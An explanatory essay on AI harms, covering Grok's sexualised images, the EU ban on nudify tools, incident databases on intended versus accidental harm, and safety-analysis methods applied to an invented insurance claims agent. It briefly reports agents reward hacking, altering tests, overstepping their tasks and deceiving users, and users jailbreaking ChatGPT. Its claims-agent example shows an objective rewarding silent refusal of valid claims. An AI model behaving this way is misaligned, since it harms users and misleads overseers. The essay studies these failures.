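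Lawsuits and prosecutors' suspicions do not prove wrongdoing, and the phrase "removed, or never built" combines two different accusations. A company that removes a working filter knows what the filter was stopping, while one that never built a filter may only have been careless. xAI marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals, so in that sense the looseness was deliberate, but this doesn't prove that the company wanted pictures of undressed schoolgirls. Recklessness seems the best description of the feature's release. The company's conduct over the following week was worse, because it left the tool running when the images were already appearing on X's own site.

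Hoffmann's categories have no obvious place between misuse and harm by design for a developer who didn't much care whether the application caused harm. Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum and treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise.

Regulators in several countries, including Britain, Malaysia and Indonesia, acted within weeks. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk assessment before releasing them, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). X had announced restrictions by then, but the Commission thought them insufficient. A spokesman said such images had to disappear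 completely, according to El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026). A breach could cost X up to 6% of its turnover. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not reached a decision. The €120 million fine it imposed on X in December 2025 concerned other matters, such as misleading verification badges.

### What the EU has banned

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, didn't mention nudify applications, but the Council and Parliament each added a ban in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and has applied since 2 December.

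The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Both bans treat suppliers and users differently.

A company may not put a system on the EU market in either of two cases. In the first, making such material is the system's intended purpose. In the second, such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. If P stands for the forbidden purpose, F for the foreseeable result and S for adequate safeguards, the law prohibits supply when

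P or (F and not S)

The EU ban covers a nudify site because of its purpose. A general image generator that can be prompted to produce the same output is legal only if it has adequate safeguards. The ban doesn't cover a model that would need substantial retraining before it could produce such images. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* reports that Sadia Berdaï, of Luxembourg's data protection authority, says the rules concern a system's purpose and use, not the technology. That description fits nudify sites, but the test for general image generators also depends partly on what the technology can do.

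Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. "Sufficiently" could be hard to judge at Grok's scale. A filter that stopped 99% of the images in CCDH's estimate would still have let through 30,000 sexualised images, about 230 of them of minors. Suppliers must therefore also correct misuse that they observe or others report. By this standard, X's week of delay would count against it whatever its original intentions.

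Openly released models are harder to deal with because nobody can recall them. According to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, a person who strips the safeguards from such a model becomes responsible for the altered version, which counts as a new system. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making the original developers liable for every conceivable abuse would cripple open research and leave the market to a few large companies. The compromise seems fair to developers, but it does little for a victim if the person who altered the model is anonymous.

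The ban on use applies only to someone who uses a system in order to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the ban probably won't cover a boy at home who undresses a classmate in a photograph, and his case has to be handled under criminal law.

The regulation's definition of intimate content leaves a larger gap. It excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual act. The images behind the outcry over Grok included fakes of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Those pictures helped bring about the ban, but it would apparently allow them. A broader ban might have caught virtual fitting rooms for swimwear, but this one may permit many of Grok's three million images.

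### The first days of the ban

On the morning the ban took effect, nine of the ten most visited nudify sites were still reachable in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested all ten with a photorealistic image of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected the image, eight began to undress the person without payment, and six produced a free nude. Krone reports that five sites produced free nudes in what appears to be the same test.

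The test does not prove a violation, because the ban protects identifiable people and the test undresses an invented one. A site could claim that it would have blocked a photograph of a real victim, though it is hard to see how it would tell the difference. To disprove that claim, investigators would have to upload a real person's photograph, so Mantzarlis suggests either giving regulators full access to how the sites process images or setting up legally protected tests with photographs that volunteers donate.

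Suppliers who break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It is less clear whether anyone will collect them, because national authorities handle most of the enforcement. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed theirs, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. As late as June, one national regulator said that nobody had fully defined how the work would be divided with the EU's AI Office, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. The Commission has the enforcement power over systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X.

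The Commission acted first against intermediaries. According to its press release, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services. The requests, made under the DSA, may lead to an investigation, but they are not a finding that anyone broke the law, as tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* points out. They are probably a better use of the Commission's time than pursuing anonymous website owners one at a time. They don't cover payment companies, which Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament and a victim of AI-generated nudes, also wants to hold responsible.

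### Laws that apply later in the chain

Other countries' laws mostly apply to an image and the people who make or spread it. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act doesn't ban nudify tools, so it probably doesn't cover a site that shows the result only to its customer.

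In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody publishes it. In 2025 the British government also proposed an offence covering AI tools made or adapted to produce child abuse images, and that December it promised to ban nudification tools more generally.

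Courts can act against operators without a special law. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites under California's unfair competition law. In June 2025, Meta sued a Hong Kong company over advertisements for such apps on its platforms. Mantzarlis still found advertisements on Meta in late 2026 for the platform behind one of the ten largest sites.

| Law | What it turns on | When it applies |
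|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, nudify applications | The system's purpose | Before release |
| EU AI Act, general image tools | Capability together with missing safeguards | Before release, and again when misuse comes to light |
| EU AI Act, professional users | The user's purpose | When the user makes the image |
| EU Digital Services Act | Missing assessment or reduction of risks by very large platforms | Before a risky new feature, and every year |
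| Data (Use and Access) Act, England and Wales | Creating or requesting an image without consent | When someone makes or requests the image |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing without consent, or failing to remove | After publication |
| San Francisco's lawsuit | Unlawful business conduct | Once the site is operating |

The rules at the bottom of the table are easier to justify because they apply once there is an identifiable act and usually an identifiable victim, but that is too late to prevent the harm. A rule based on an application's purpose applies earlier and is simple to apply to a site that advertises what it does. A site can easily evade that rule by advertising something else, which is why the EU needed the second test. The second test covers a "photo editor" that undresses people, but it leads to a long argument about which safeguards are adequate.

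### Harm by design that states permit

Hoffmann places some military systems in the same category as nudify applications. The developer and operator of an AI system that selects targets, or of a drone that steers itself onto one, both intend it to do harm. Yet the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The law of armed conflict governs their use instead. It requires forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. Hoffmann advises that governments can prohibit systems whose harm is unacceptable, but where society accepts the harm, they should limit it to what is necessary, with clear responsibilities and independent oversight.

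One argument for treating nudify applications differently from military targeting systems is that their harms serve different purposes. A state defending itself may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, and a more accurate targeting system might spare civilians whom a cruder weapon would have killed. A state that gave up such systems on its own could leave its people exposed to an enemy that kept them. Nobody has a comparable right to undress a stranger in a photograph. Banning nudify applications sacrifices almost nothing of value, because people may still lawfully use the same technology with the consent of the person depicted.

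But a wrongly chosen target dies, and the state that chose the target usually investigates itself behind military secrecy. Hoffmann's limits depend on independent oversight bodies that can see what happened. A targeting system can also have the same kind of error as Optum's program if it predicts something measurable, such as patterns of phone use, instead of whether a person is a fighter. Suppose that 10,000 of a million people are fighters, and that a system flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It flags 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians, so an officer who trusted the list would be wrong more often than right, even though the system classifies 99% of civilians correctly.

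States have also banned weapons outright when they judged that rules on use would not contain the harm, as with chemical weapons and blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. So it is defensible to treat nudify applications and targeting systems differently, but only when the operators of the military systems can keep to the limits on their use. If they can't, the permission to harm enemy soldiers does not cover what those systems do.

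## How often harm is accidental and how often intended

Hoffmann found six mechanisms of harm in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that has collected more than 1,200 cases, mostly from news reports, in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The harm is intended in three of the mechanisms and accidental in the other three. One of the intentional mechanisms is harm by design, which covers nudify applications and targeting systems.

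| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Online marketplaces allegedly rigged their search results to favour their own products |
| Misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | 4chan users made a voice generator imitate celebrities saying hateful things |
| Attack | Someone subverts the system | Users wrote prompts that got round ChatGPT's safeguards |
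| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased output | An Arkansas program miscalculated home care for over 19% of the people it served |
| Failure of human oversight | People don't catch or overrule a bad output | Software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still declared more than half of those invalid |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where someone puts it | Starbucks' scheduling program gave staff unpredictable hours |

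Hoffmann checked the scheme by applying it to a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures played a part in 89 of them, or 44.5%, far more than any other mechanism. One incident can involve several of the six mechanisms, so their counts don't add up to 200.

In 48 of the 200 incidents (24%), Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse. Somebody apparently meant harm in all 48, but outsiders usually can't see which model a system runs on, so they don't know whether a developer built it to do harm or a user misused an ordinary model. A ban may suit an application built to do harm, while misuse calls for better safeguards on the model. With a sample of this size, chance could move the 24% figure by about six percentage points either way.

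Outsiders seldom know how a developer reached its decisions, so they often can't tell negligence or recklessness from intent. Hoffmann counts such borderline cases as unintentional, which is fair to the accused but lowers the count of intended harm. If 20 of the 200 incidents were borderline, for instance, counting them as intentional would raise the intentional share by ten percentage points.

None of the six mechanisms corresponds to a wrong objective, so the 89 AI failures are not a count of specification errors. Optum's program could count as an AI failure, a category that includes biased output, or as integration harm, because its cost forecasts were accurate. Hoffmann puts the Starbucks program under integration harm because it pursued cost savings and disregarded what the staff needed.

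### What the labels for intent mean

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page sorts 988 incidents by categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its "Intent" label marks 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. A separate label, "Entity", is easy to confuse with "Intent" but records the main cause of each incident: AI for 699, humans for 281 and neither for 8.

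An incident attributed to AI can still be intentional. At least 127 were, because that many intentional incidents remain even if all 281 incidents attributed to humans and all 8 others were intentional. A fake video could be one of them, since an AI system made it and somebody wanted it made.

The categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI Risk Repository*. They found 74 documents that classify AI risks by searching the literature and asking experts for recommendations, and extracted 1,725 risks from them. To classify the risks by cause, they started with Yampolskiy's existing scheme and revised it until it fitted the risks. In the final scheme, a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and unintentional if it is an unexpected one.

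Slattery and colleagues had enough information to classify 1,480 of the risks by cause. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. These shares reflect what people have written about rather than how often harm has occurred. A danger that ten documents name can appear ten times, even if it has never hurt anybody, and the repository doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page has an older set of labels for 100 incidents. An incident counts as "deliberate or expected" if the system probably acted roughly as at least one of the people responsible for it expected.

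| Labels | What they classify | Intentional | Unintentional | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, older CSET labels | 100 incidents | 4% | 72% | 24% |
| AI Incident Database, MIT labels | 988 incidents | 42% | 57% | 1% |
| Slattery and colleagues | 1,480 risks named in documents | 35% | 35% | 30% |

The jump from 4% to 42% between the first two rows has several possible causes. The definitions differ, and the older labels left a quarter of the incidents undecided, while the newer ones left almost none. The incidents have also changed. The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies the MIT categories to a more recent copy of the database and covers 1,600 incidents, according to its page *How is AI harming us?* Its *Incident overview* puts the intentional share at about half and lists deepfake video as the most common purpose of the systems involved. Its *Incident timeline*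 shows this share rising every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

Cheap image and voice generators have probably made intended harm more common. But the size of the increase is uncertain, because the trend also reflects what journalists choose to cover and what people submit.

### Labels written by language models

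Language models produced the MIT labels in both the database and the tracker. In a pilot described in *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers classified ten incidents, first separately and then together, and eight models classified the same incidents. The labels for cause were the easiest, and every model agreed with the reviewers' joint answers more often than the reviewers had agreed with each other.

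Ten incidents is a very small sample. The score for cause also combines entity, intent and timing, and timing is almost always the same, since 97% of the incidents on the database's MIT page happened after deployment. A model can therefore get close to a third of the score without classifying anything difficult.

Larger checks of other labels give mixed results. For *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a researcher hand-coded 100 incidents for whether people had relied on AI too much, and agreed with the models' labels on 78 of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.53. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), human raters agreed with the model more than with one another when deciding which incidents matched a question about injuries from self-driving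 vehicles. Their average kappa was 0.69 with the model and 0.56 with one another, though both averages come from only a handful of pairs of raters.

Agreement between the models and the reviewers is also limited as evidence about intent. In the tracker's pilot, the reviewers read the same reports as the models and could not use outside information, so the test shows only whether a model reads a news story as an expert would. Both may still be wrong about what the developer wanted, especially if the journalist didn't know.

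### Whether a bad objective was the cause

The older CSET labels come closest to counting wrong objectives. They list "specification" as a cause in 45 of the 100 incidents, meaning that the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator. This definition is broader than specification error, since it would also cover an agent that had the right reward but learned the wrong goal, and might cover some systems that simply worked badly.

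De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) attempted a more direct test in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They used a language model to pick out 286 workplace incidents from 1,256 in the database and to identify the tasks that AI had performed in them. This left 214 incidents with 482 "task occurrences", each one task in one incident. They also asked 202 workers which of two opposite traits they would want in an AI system for tasks they knew well, such as whether it should be practical or imaginative when drafting a legal case.

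For each task occurrence, the researchers then counted misalignment as a cause if the model judged that the system had shown the trait workers didn't want and that the incident wouldn't have happened had the system shown the opposite trait. By this test, misalignment contributed to 378 of the 482 task occurrences and 179 of the 214 incidents (83.6%).

That number is much less alarming than it looks, because "misaligned" here means only that the system had a trait workers would not have chosen. In the most common mismatch, which made up 58.8% of the misaligned task occurrences, the system was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Asking whether an incident would have happened if the system had been precise is close to asking whether it would have happened without the mistake. Some other trait pairs have the same problem. When a legal research tool invented court cases for a South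 African legal team, the study classed it as too imaginative, but most people would call that a malfunction.

The study also lacks a comparison with work that went well. If 80% of uneventful tasks involve a system more basic than workers would like, a similar figure among incidents is little evidence of what causes them. Two researchers checked the model's answers for 100 incidents and largely agreed with them, but the team accepts that the method can't establish causation as a controlled experiment could.

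To judge how far developers were responsible, the researchers surveyed 197 of them about the same traits. If the surveyed developers preferred the trait that workers didn't want, the researchers attributed the misalignment to developers. They report doing so for 74% of the misaligned task occurrences, although their counts, 293 of 378, come to 78%. The larger weakness is that the surveyed developers weren't the people who built the systems in the incidents, so their preferences are only indirect evidence of what those builders wanted.

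Even a developer who chose the unwanted trait may not have wanted the harm. Amazon used software to manage the drivers in its Flex delivery program and dismissed some largely on measures of punctuality. The software penalized drivers for delays caused by traffic and weather. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues quote an engineer who said people inside Amazon thought the program's benefits far outweighed the "collateral damage". If Amazon expected wrongful dismissals and accepted them, they were intentional by the MIT definition, because they were an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. They would be unintentional under a narrower definition that counts only harm that was the aim.

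### Complaints about agents

Many failures of AI agents never reach the news. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and from the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model sorted the reports by type and severity, but nobody has verified the events they describe.

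| Severity | Meaning | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor | A loss the user could recover from | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant | Recovery had a real cost | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe | Irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | No usable rating | 27 | 0.7% |

Nearly four in five reports therefore describe little or no lasting damage. The 121 severe ones would still be serious if true.

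An essay about the collection, also called *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, describes it as more than three thousand examples of reward hacking. But its makers labeled only 217 reports, or 6.0%, as reward hacking. Adding every report of a faked measurement or an altered test brings the total to at most 349, or 9.7%. The most common specific label, at 43.4%, is overeagerness, which covers agents that do more than the user asked. The essay groups overeagerness with reward hacking, on the theory that training rewarded agents more for finishing tasks than for respecting limits. This may be true of many cases, and OpenAI found something like it in the training of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But a user's complaint doesn't show which reward taught an agent to behave as it did.

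METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is smaller and better documented, with 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own tests, 24 from public material and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. It graded 25 of the 44 as involving both deception and overreach, in which the agent knowingly goes beyond its task. METR chose the 18 from its own tests because they were interesting, and it excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the 25 aren't a measure of how often agents deceive people.

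METR describes these acts as deliberate, meaning deliberate on the agent's part. The user did not want them, and presumably neither did the developer. A database with a single label for intent can record such an event only as intentional or unintentional, and either label leaves out part of what happened.

### From recorded incidents to real harm

The share of intended harm in a database matches the share in the world only if intended and accidental harms are equally likely to be recorded. The MIT labels mark 416 incidents as intentional and 560 as unintentional, but these counts are compatible with very different true shares. If intended harms are three times as likely to be recorded, the 416 must be divided by three, which gives about 139 and a true intentional share of 20%. If accidental harms are three times as likely to be recorded, the true intentional share is 69%.

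Hoffmann suspects that the records overrepresent misuse and miss less spectacular harms, because the database depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories. Optum's program supports this suspicion, since its fault came to light only when researchers compared its scores with medical records. Intended harm can also stay hidden. A person may never learn that someone made a fake nude of them, and a fraud victim may not know that the caller's voice was artificial. Unnoticed errors in scores and rankings are probably the largest gap in the records, but no one has measured it.

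Incident counts also don't show how many people each incident affected. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which merged three databases into 1,901 incidents, counts one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists how to treat repeated failures among the field's unsettled questions. Suppose a faulty program denies care to 10,000 patients, and nine people each make a fake video of one victim. A database may record ten incidents, nine of them intentional, although the faulty program harmed more than 99.9% of the victims.

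Calculating a rate of harm also requires knowing how often people used the systems without harm, and none of these collections includes that number. The study of 20,574 coding sessions mentioned earlier at least had a known number of sessions, but the 3,607 complaints about agents come from an unknown number of uses. If people used agents three times as much and each use became half as risky, the number of complaints would still rise by half.

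## How to analyse the risks of an application's objective

Incident records cover only harm that somebody noticed and reported. To find a bad objective before release, developers have to work out from the application itself how it could do harm. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) traces this kind of analysis to the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many of their losses came from avoidable flaws in design and human factors. Safety engineers have since developed several methods, and researchers have begun to try them on AI.

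In an invented example, a home insurer gives an AI agent 20,000 claims a month and tells it to close cases as cheaply as possible. Of these claims, 16,000 are valid, and the agent closes 480 of them (3%) without paying. One in eight affected customers complains, so the insurer learns of 60 errors and misses the other 420. If it relies on complaints, it will estimate that the agent is wrong about only 0.4% of valid claims, instead of 3%.

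### Questions to answer before release

An analyst can work down the table below, though later answers often mean going back to change earlier ones.

| Step | Answer for the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Describe the application and its operating limits | It decides home insurance claims of up to $5,000 from written documents |
| List losses and hazards | A family can't afford to repair its home, because the system closed a valid claim without paying |
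| Write what the firm wants beside what the software computes | Wanted: pay valid claims promptly and refuse the rest. Computed: average cost per closed case |
| Ask what the computed objective leaves out | Whether the decision was right |
| Ask what would score well without being wanted | Refusing valid claims from people who won't complain |
| Check that the task can be done | Not if a builder's report is missing and the agent has to close the case anyway |
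| Ask who can change the objective | Managers, the model's supplier, and anyone who hides instructions in a claim document |
| Ask who might want harm | Dishonest claimants, and managers whose bonuses depend on low payouts |
| Choose controls and a condition for not releasing | Audits of refused claims, and a test the agent must pass first |

A simple calculation shows how badly the computed objective fits. Suppose the average valid claim is worth $1,000 and costs $20 to process, so paying it costs the insurer $1,020. A wrong refusal costs $5 to send. If the customer complains, the insurer spends another $120 handling the complaint and then pays the $1,000. With one complaint for every eight wrong refusals, the expected cost of a wrong refusal is 5 + (120 + 1,000)/8, or $145, so an agent that only minimised cost would refuse every valid claim. If the agent refuses just 3% of them, something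 other than its objective is limiting its refusals, such as behaviour learned in earlier training.

A penalty for each complaint would make payment the cheaper choice for the agent only if it exceeded 8 × (1,020 − 145), or $7,000, which is seven times the average claim. With a penalty that large, the agent could score well by discouraging complaints.

When a document is missing, an agent that must close every case has to guess. It needs a way to leave the case open without losing points, which OpenAI's agents lacked in July 2026.

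### Rating each possible failure

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst divides a system into parts or steps, then lists the ways each could fail and the effects of each failure. The analyst usually rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to notice in time). The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number, and the team works first on the failures with the highest numbers.

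| Failure of the claims agent | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the same reminder twice | 2 | 9 | 2 | 36 |
| Misreads the amount on an invoice | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |
| Refuses emergency housing after a fire | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |
| Refuses a valid claim and hears no complaint | 7 | 6 | 9 | 378 |

The detection rating is useful here because it moves the unseen refusals to the top. But the product gives a misread invoice the same priority as a refused housing claim that leaves a family with nowhere to sleep. The ratings only put failures in order, but multiplying them treats a severity of 10 as two and a half times as bad as a severity of 4. The thousand possible combinations of ratings also yield just 120 different products, so very different failures often tie. A small disagreement between analysts can then break the tie. If one analyst rates detection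 of the refused housing claim 5 instead of 4, its product rises from 120 to 150.

The product can also fall while the harm stays the same. If the insurer gets better at noticing silent refusals, it might lower their detection rating from 9 to 3, which cuts the product from 378 to 126. But this reduces the harm only if somebody then reopens the claims. A team can avoid much of this problem by looking at the most severe failures first, whatever their product, and by keeping the three ratings visible.

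Khlaaf (2023) raises a more basic objection in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. FMEA suits hardware parts that wear out or break at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and recur whenever the conditions for them do. The claims agent's refusals of valid claims are systematic failures, so its 3% rate could change overnight with a different mix of claims.

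FMEA also depends on what the analyst counts as a failure. If the agent's function is "close cases cheaply", a wrong refusal counts as a success and never gets into the table. An FMEA that treated Optum's program as a cost forecast would also have missed its main fault. The method is still useful for finding misread invoices and lost payments, but the analyst has to judge failure by what the firm wants.

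### Starting from the loss

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, explain why with an example from Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. No part of any car had failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI, which can operate exactly as trained and still create hazards.

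The method has four steps, and the first is to define the purpose of the analysis. Stakeholders name the losses they find unacceptable, which according to *E-LENS* (2025) can include loss of fairness or reputation as well as assets. The analyst then lists hazards for the system as a whole, assuming a worst-case environment. One hazard is "the system closes a valid claim without paying it". Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the system must pay a valid claim before closing it. Another constraint is that if the system does close a valid claim unpaid, the insurer must detect the closure and reopen the claim. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and avoiding words such as "unsafe" and "unintended".

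The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders and what information comes back. Managers instruct the agent, the agent decides the claims, and a payment system sends the money. The managers receive the number of closed cases, their average cost and the complaints. The diagram shows a serious gap, because the managers receive no information about the 420 customers who stay silent.

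Next, the analyst takes each control action, meaning each order in the diagram, and looks for the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four kinds of unsafe control action. For the agent's order to pay, they look like this:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the order | The agent closes a valid claim without ordering payment |
| Giving the order | The agent orders payment of a forged claim |
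| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent orders payment for a roof repair after rain has ruined the house |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | The agent stops hotel payments while the family's home is still uninhabitable |

The final step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe order might occur or why a safe one might not take effect. The agent may refuse a valid claim because its objective counts the payout as a cost. If the insurer retrains it on closed cases and treats silence as satisfaction, 420 of its 480 wrong refusals will count as cheap successes. The agent may also correctly order a payment that then goes to an old bank account. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions and missing design requirements among the causes that the method can help to anticipate, and treating silence as satisfaction is an example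 of both.

Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete". The four kinds are complete for any order in the diagram, but the analysis may not be, because the analyst can still overlook a loss or leave out a person who gives orders. An insurer that didn't list hardship among its customers as a loss could follow every step and find nothing wrong with the refusals.

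STPA deliberately ignores likelihood. Leveson and Thomas say that an analyst should record an unsafe order even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. This is a sound way to find hazards, and a team can rank them by the losses they lead to. But that ranking doesn't separate a rare hazard from a common one that leads to the same loss.

### Operating limits and likelihood

To make analyses less vague, Khlaaf borrows the idea of an operational design domain from automated driving. This domain describes the conditions in which a system's designers expect it to work properly. An automated car, for example, may be safe on a highway in clear weather but not on city streets. For other AI applications, Khlaaf uses five categories: the field of use, the people involved, the part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads, protected characteristics such as race and disability,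 and assets. The assessor goes through the categories and their combinations and records the hazards of each. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier is more likely to miss cancer on darker skin because its training images don't properly represent some groups.

Language is one of the protected characteristics on the list, and checking it could show that the claims agent makes more errors for some groups than for others. Suppose 1,600 of the valid claims come from people writing in a second language, and the agent wrongly refuses 192 of these (12%) but only 288 of the other 14,400 (2%). The total is still 480 wrongly refused claims, or 3% of all valid claims.

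Khlaaf rates the skin-cancer hazard 2B, meaning critical severity and probable occurrence. She describes this index as the product of the two, but the label lists them separately. She also concedes that nobody yet knows how to estimate such likelihoods well for AI, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

Probabilistic risk assessment tries to estimate the likelihood of a loss by following the chain of events that leads to it and multiplying their probabilities. A short chain of this kind gives the number of unseen wrong refusals: 16,000 × 0.03 × 7/8 = 420. The analyst has to estimate each probability given the events before it, so the 7/8 here is the chance of silence after a wrong refusal.

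PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* helps assessors trace the chains between a system and the harm it could cause, in both directions. It sorts the relevant facts into the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (how it interacts with its surroundings) and the areas of life where people could be harmed. Assessors who start from the claims agent's skill at writing letters might realise that it could talk customers out of complaining. If they started from a family's financial loss and worked backwards, they would find that the agent can close a claim without a second opinion. The taxonomy's two most detailed levels, which are meant to name individual hazards, still lack examples on the project's website, so assessors have to supply their own for now.

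Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, draw on theories of industrial accidents. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in a system whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one quickly affects the others. They rate both properties, then consider whether a person could step in before an error did damage, which depends on how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how visible the system's state is, how closely people watch it, and how easily they could correct it. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend adding an oversight component or a monitoring routine if the delay is very short and people can't see or aren't watching what happens, and a backup that doesn't use AI if operators can neither correct the AI easily nor take it offline.

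Analysts estimate the maximum damage by imagining that a human adversary controls the AI and is trying to do as much harm as possible. An adversary who controlled the claims agent could refuse all 16,000 valid claims, worth $16 million a month. Accidents will almost always do much less damage than this, but a high maximum means the insurer needs human oversight and safeguards that don't depend on AI.

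### Trials on AI systems

Williams and Yampolskiy tested their guide on a robot vacuum cleaner, the fictional computer HAL 9000 and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. For Tay, they recommend that a person check each tweet before it is posted. That would probably have worked, but they made the recommendation already knowing what had happened with Tay. Their prediction for the vacuum cleaner was less successful. They put the maximum damage at a few hundred dollars, but added a note that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

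One of Williams and Yampolskiy's ratings also suits factories better than offices, because it estimates the potential damage to other people partly from how much energy the system uses or produces. Tay gets a low rating, although they elsewhere call its damage potential high. The claims agent would also get a low rating, since refusing a claim takes little energy. They say that the guide still needs to be applied to real systems.

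*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) is a case study that applies both FMEA and STPA to the development of text-to-image models. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that this kind of comparison favoured STPA, which gave a more structured way to look for sources of harm and covered hazards from the surrounding context, such as how a company organises development and builds a model into a product. Machine-learning practitioners also liked that STPA begins with harms. These results concern how well the methods help people find hazards, and don't show that the resulting products hurt fewer people.

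In the handbook, Leveson makes the much stronger claim that in every comparison she knows of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at far lower cost. She developed the method, and the handbook cites presentations at the method's own workshops for some of the evidence, so comparisons by outsiders would be more convincing. Her argument that a search for broken parts will miss faults in the requirements doesn't depend on those comparisons, and Optum's program and the claims agent both support it.

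### Choosing controls and a reason not to release

The best control for the claims agent is a better objective. The insurer could leave payouts out of the agent's costs and credit it only for correct decisions. To do that, the insurer has to find out which decisions were correct, and complaints are a poor guide.

Auditing refused claims works better. If the agent also refuses all 4,000 invalid claims, it makes 4,480 refusals a month, and 10.7% of them are wrong. A random sample of 200 refusals would contain about 21 wrong ones, while a sample of 200 from all 20,000 claims would contain about five. The insurer should also reopen the wrongly refused claims it finds and look for others like them.

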